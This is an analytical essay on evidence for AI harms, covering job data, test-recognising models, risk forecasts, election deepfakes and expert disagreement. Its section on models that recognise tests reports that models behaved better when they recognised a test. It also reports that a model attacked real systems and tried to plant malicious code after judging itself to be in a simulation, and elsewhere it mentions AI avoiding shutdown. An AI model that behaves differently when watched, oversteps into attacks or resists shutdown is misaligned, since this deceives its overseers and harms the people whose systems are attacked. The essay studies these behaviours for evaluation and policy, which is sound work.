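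This comparison does not control for changes that affect only some jobs within a firm, such as remote work, which Lambert and Schindler raise as a rival explanation. Programming is one of the jobs most exposed to AI and also one of the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Young programmers could then fall behind even if no firm used AI.

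Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had considered this possibility in 2025. They found a similar pattern after leaving out occupations that people can do remotely, which is evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation. Both causes could still contribute, and the two explanations predict different things.

| Where to look | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
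| Exposed jobs that people must do on site | Young workers fall behind | Little or no gap |
| Remote jobs that AI does badly | Little or no gap | Young workers fall behind |
| Similar firms with different AI use | Larger gap at firms that use more AI | Little difference |
| Firms that call staff back to the office | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

To make the last two comparisons, researchers need payroll records linked to each firm's use of AI and its rules on working from home. American payroll data alone do not show which firms use AI or what for. The Danish researchers who found no effect on earnings or hours came closer to this by linking a survey of workers' chatbot use to official employment records.

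Payroll records also leave out people who never found work. Researchers could follow recent graduates in each subject and count how many are unemployed, in other kinds of jobs or still studying. If graduates in subjects exposed to AI did worse than others only after employers in their field adopted it, that would be much stronger evidence of harm from AI than a general rise in graduate unemployment.

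A government can help young workers before it knows the cause. Paying firms to train beginners could be useful whether the cause is AI or remote work, whereas a tax on AI would do little for young workers if the cause were remote work.

### Models that recognise tests

When harm is hard to see, governments have to rely more on tests. But a model may behave better in a test it recognises than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025.

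Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. In o3, such actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so the researchers altered that reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning was changed to state that the model was being tested, and more common when it was changed to state the opposite. The researchers concluded that better recognition of tests could explain part of the improvement.

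Test results could be misleading if models recognise tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks, except when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. If the next model recognises 98% of tests and is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.1%. The new model will look ten times as safe, but it will still misbehave in 5% of real tasks.

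In 2026 there were also cases of the opposite mistake. As described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding it was in a simulation. A model that has learned to treat odd situations as tests may therefore be careless when one is real.

Recognising that a situation is real may not be enough to make a model stop, either. In October, Anthropic published a review of the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to act this way. If Anthropic measured this improvement in tests, the finding is open to the same doubt as Apollo's.

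Developers can reduce the doubt by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it misbehaves in records of real use. If the rates are similar, the model's ability to recognize tests probably matters little. If misbehavior is much more common in real use, the test results are falsely reassuring. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without access to the companies' records.

### What quiet years do show

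Large harms are hard to hide, so years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If an AI-assisted attack had killed thousands of people or shut down a country's power for a week, people would know about the damage, though perhaps not about AI's part in it. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that models of that time would soon cause such a disaster should now be less confident.

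Common harms are also likely to produce at least one public report, even when reporting is poor. If each victim has only a 1% chance of producing a report, the chance of at least one is about 10% with ten victims, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. So if people can recognise a harm, a lack of reports is good evidence that it isn't happening on a large scale.

The argument is weaker for rare disasters. If one person thought in late 2022 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% a year, and another thought it was 1%, the first would have given four years without a catastrophe a 66% chance, and the second 96%. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 59%, a small increase from 50%.

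Even this calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout. The models of 2023 could not carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, so their harmless record is weak evidence about the safety of models that can. The most capable models have been in use for only a few months.

The harms most likely to escape notice are spread across many people and have other common causes. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year. If chatbots caused 200 more deaths a year, the total would rise by 0.4%, too little to stand out from normal year-to-year variation.

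## Whether forecasts of AI harm can guide policy

If a harm is too rare or too thinly spread to show up in statistics, governments may have to rely on forecasts. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are guesses, and that governments should not restrict anyone because of them.

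### How a forecaster can justify a probability

The most common way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Nobody has a comparable group of cases for extinction by AI. People have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

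A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, which no theory predicts nearly as well.

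Forecasters must then rely on their own judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

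Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can tell from forecasters' track records whom to trust about AI. They argue that success at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting AI, and that scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting that the first is better, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule.

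These numbers are much smaller if both forecasters answer the same questions, because their scores then differ only on the rare events. By a standard calculation, about 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 about events with a true probability below 1%. An institute could collect that many over several years. Researchers can therefore measure whether someone exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not whether that person predicts an AI catastrophe well.

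Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They examine possible reasons for underestimation in less detail, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. Someone can accept that principle about government without believing that the risk is low.

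The November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal raises similar doubts about the scenarios behind the forecasts. It discusses a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, of ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gas to do so. The essay objects that an AI able to take over so much industry unnoticed could presumably make more warheads too. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would also be unthinkable. Forecasters who drop that standard will have more past cases to work with, because smaller disasters are more common.

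### Deciding without a reliable number

A decision to wait also rests on an implied probability, as the worked example showed. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how can they be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it?

Governments act on uncertain judgements in other fields. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama heard estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% of the probability that bin Laden was in the house. The analysts had no set of similar cases from which to calculate that probability, but Obama ordered the raid. However, they had watched the house for months, and their estimates differed by a factor of about two, while some of the tournament's estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

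Estimates may differ widely without affecting a decision. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify a particular measure. In one case from the earlier example, the threshold was 2.3%, so the median AI expert would act and the median superforecaster would wait. If the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to about 0.24% and both would act. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 20% and both would wait.

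Another reader of the 2024 essay points out that forecasts about AI usually include whatever the forecaster expects companies and governments to do. If someone gives a probability of 1% because they expect strict regulation, a government cannot use that 1% as a reason not to regulate. Scientists can avoid this problem with asteroids by estimating the risk on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and then working out how much a deflection would help.

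Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single estimate of the probability of extinction is too weak a basis for an expensive ban. But their argument gives much less support to their view that restrictions are unnecessary, because that view also depends on a judgement about the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander adds that the policies should also help if it is high. Requirements to test models and report incidents could meet both conditions.

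### Forecasts of what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects, which people can check within a few years. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated AI on all four results in the table below, which gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

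| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants did not underestimate every technology. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

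Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. A government therefore cannot choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk by trusting whichever group was more accurate in the short term. The superforecasters made larger errors about AI, but this does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the median expert in a late 2025 survey also appears to be substantially underestimating progress. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%.

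A reader points out, though, that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, so scores on later sets may be lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

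Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error is unfortunate because real attacks have followed test results in hacking. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly finds that forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but that they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

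The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast, and it later raised that estimate to about 75%. A development the scenario expected after 24 months would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second.

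Such grades depend on what counts as success. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog cited METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that had passed a popular programming test. By the maintainers' standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about eight minutes instead of about 50.

Given this record, a government could reasonably prepare for AI to gain abilities sooner than the typical expert expects, but later than *AI 2027* described. It would still have to work out how much harm those abilities would cause.

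### Election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. Many countries held elections that year, so researchers could compare the warning with what happened.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that half involved no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making each of the 39 deceptive items without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. For example, someone used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote, but a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

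The two argue that people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe, so producing more of them changes few votes. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European elections. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports that the institute found considerably more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount.

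The institute found no conclusive evidence that such content had meaningfully affected an election result in 2024, but it did find harms other than those most people had predicted. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, and a candidate who suffered online abuse after people wrongly accused him of being fake.

In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) think it is too early to call fears of such an impact mistaken. After months of work, their team had found only 71 examples of AI use. Meta and Google label some political advertisements that use AI, but researchers cannot search by label, so the team had to check the advertisements one by one. The true number could therefore be much higher.

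The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test of the fear that AI would sway voters. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), yet the Democrats won the landslide that many polls had predicted. One advertisement showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible, but he won his Senate race in Texas.

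This is good evidence that the advertisements did not decide the election, but the Republicans might have lost by more without them. Many of the advertisements were too absurd to fool anyone, but one Republican strategist expects voters to be unable to spot them by 2028.

Voters may also get wrong information from chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. When a researcher tested chatbots' answers about voting times, places and rules, about 92% to 95% were right. But 8% of adults is more than 20 million people, so if each had asked one such question, they would have received over a million wrong answers.

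Some experts now say the greater danger is a slow loss of trust, which election results cannot show. That may be true, but it differs from the forecast people made in 2024. To test it, researchers could ask voters every year whether they believe that a set of genuine recordings is real.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Elections without a deepfake disaster could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that precautions worked. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* reports that 20 American states had laws on AI election content in 2024, 15 of them from that year. Google and OpenAI also took precautions, stopping their chatbots from answering many election questions.

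If the state laws on deepfakes were the main reason for the lack of harm, deepfakes should have done more damage in the 30 states without such laws. Researchers cannot reliably make that comparison with 71 known examples, especially since online videos cross state borders. Searchable labels on political advertisements would help researchers compare states.

Another approach is to check whether a precaution worked well enough to explain the result. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that found significant flaws in chatbots' safeguards. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own. If people could get fakes so easily and elections still went fairly normally, the safeguards probably were not the main reason, though they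 may have stopped some attempts.

The clearest evidence comes from precautions that people later drop. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, partly for fear that people would use the full model to mass-produce misinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No wave of misinformation followed even though anyone could then download the full model, so the delay is unlikely to have prevented one.

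That does not make the delay unreasonable, because OpenAI could not have known the outcome in February and waiting nine months did little harm. The delay also gave little protection, since two recent computer science graduates had published their own version of the full model by August. But false alarms make later warnings less credible. In 2024, Casado was still citing GPT-2 as an argument against new AI rules.

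The fear was also more accurate about language models in general than about GPT-2. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. People had feared this kind of misuse in 2019, but it came years later, with far better models, and was still small in scale.

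### A forecast about jobs

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. His forecast could still come true by May 2030. The payroll data described earlier show young workers in exposed jobs falling behind, but nothing close to the loss of half those jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a lasting problem but not such a collapse. At the 15 leading technology companies, people with up to a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median forecast for 2040 is 7.8% among experts and 10% among superforecasters. Some panelists attribute the low figures to AI, and others to the wider economy.

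Checking whether unemployment has reached 10% will be easy, but people will disagree about whether AI caused it. The claim about entry-level jobs is even harder to judge, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without eliminating any existing jobs. Amodei also said only that this "could" happen. Before basing policy on such a forecast, a government should ask for a probability, a date and the statistic that will be used to judge it.

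### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also studied why people disagree so strongly about AI catastrophe. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. People at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried experts, so this group does not represent AI experts in general.

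For eight weeks in spring 2023, the two groups read background material, debated and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' went from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. If governments responded to the lower estimates by paying less attention to AI risk, they would remove one of the reasons the estimates fell.

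Participants also looked for cruxes, events observable by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unconvincing but would take such a demonstration seriously. The worried experts would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet the participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

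Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that helps explain why experts expect cruxes to change their forecasts so little. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower it to 6.2%. Without the discovery, the estimate should rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%. The discovery would greatly change the expert's estimate, but the expert thinks it is unlikely.

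Most of the disagreement was about events further in the future. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried experts gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes that also included a drastic fall in population or well-being. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried experts pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others.

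There appears to be no published account of how the cruxes have turned out so far, and many run until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face did not settle the question about METR, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

If even the best crux would close only a twentieth of the gap between these two groups, governments should not expect them to agree on a probability by 2030. But the groups may not need to agree on a probability to support the same policies. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.
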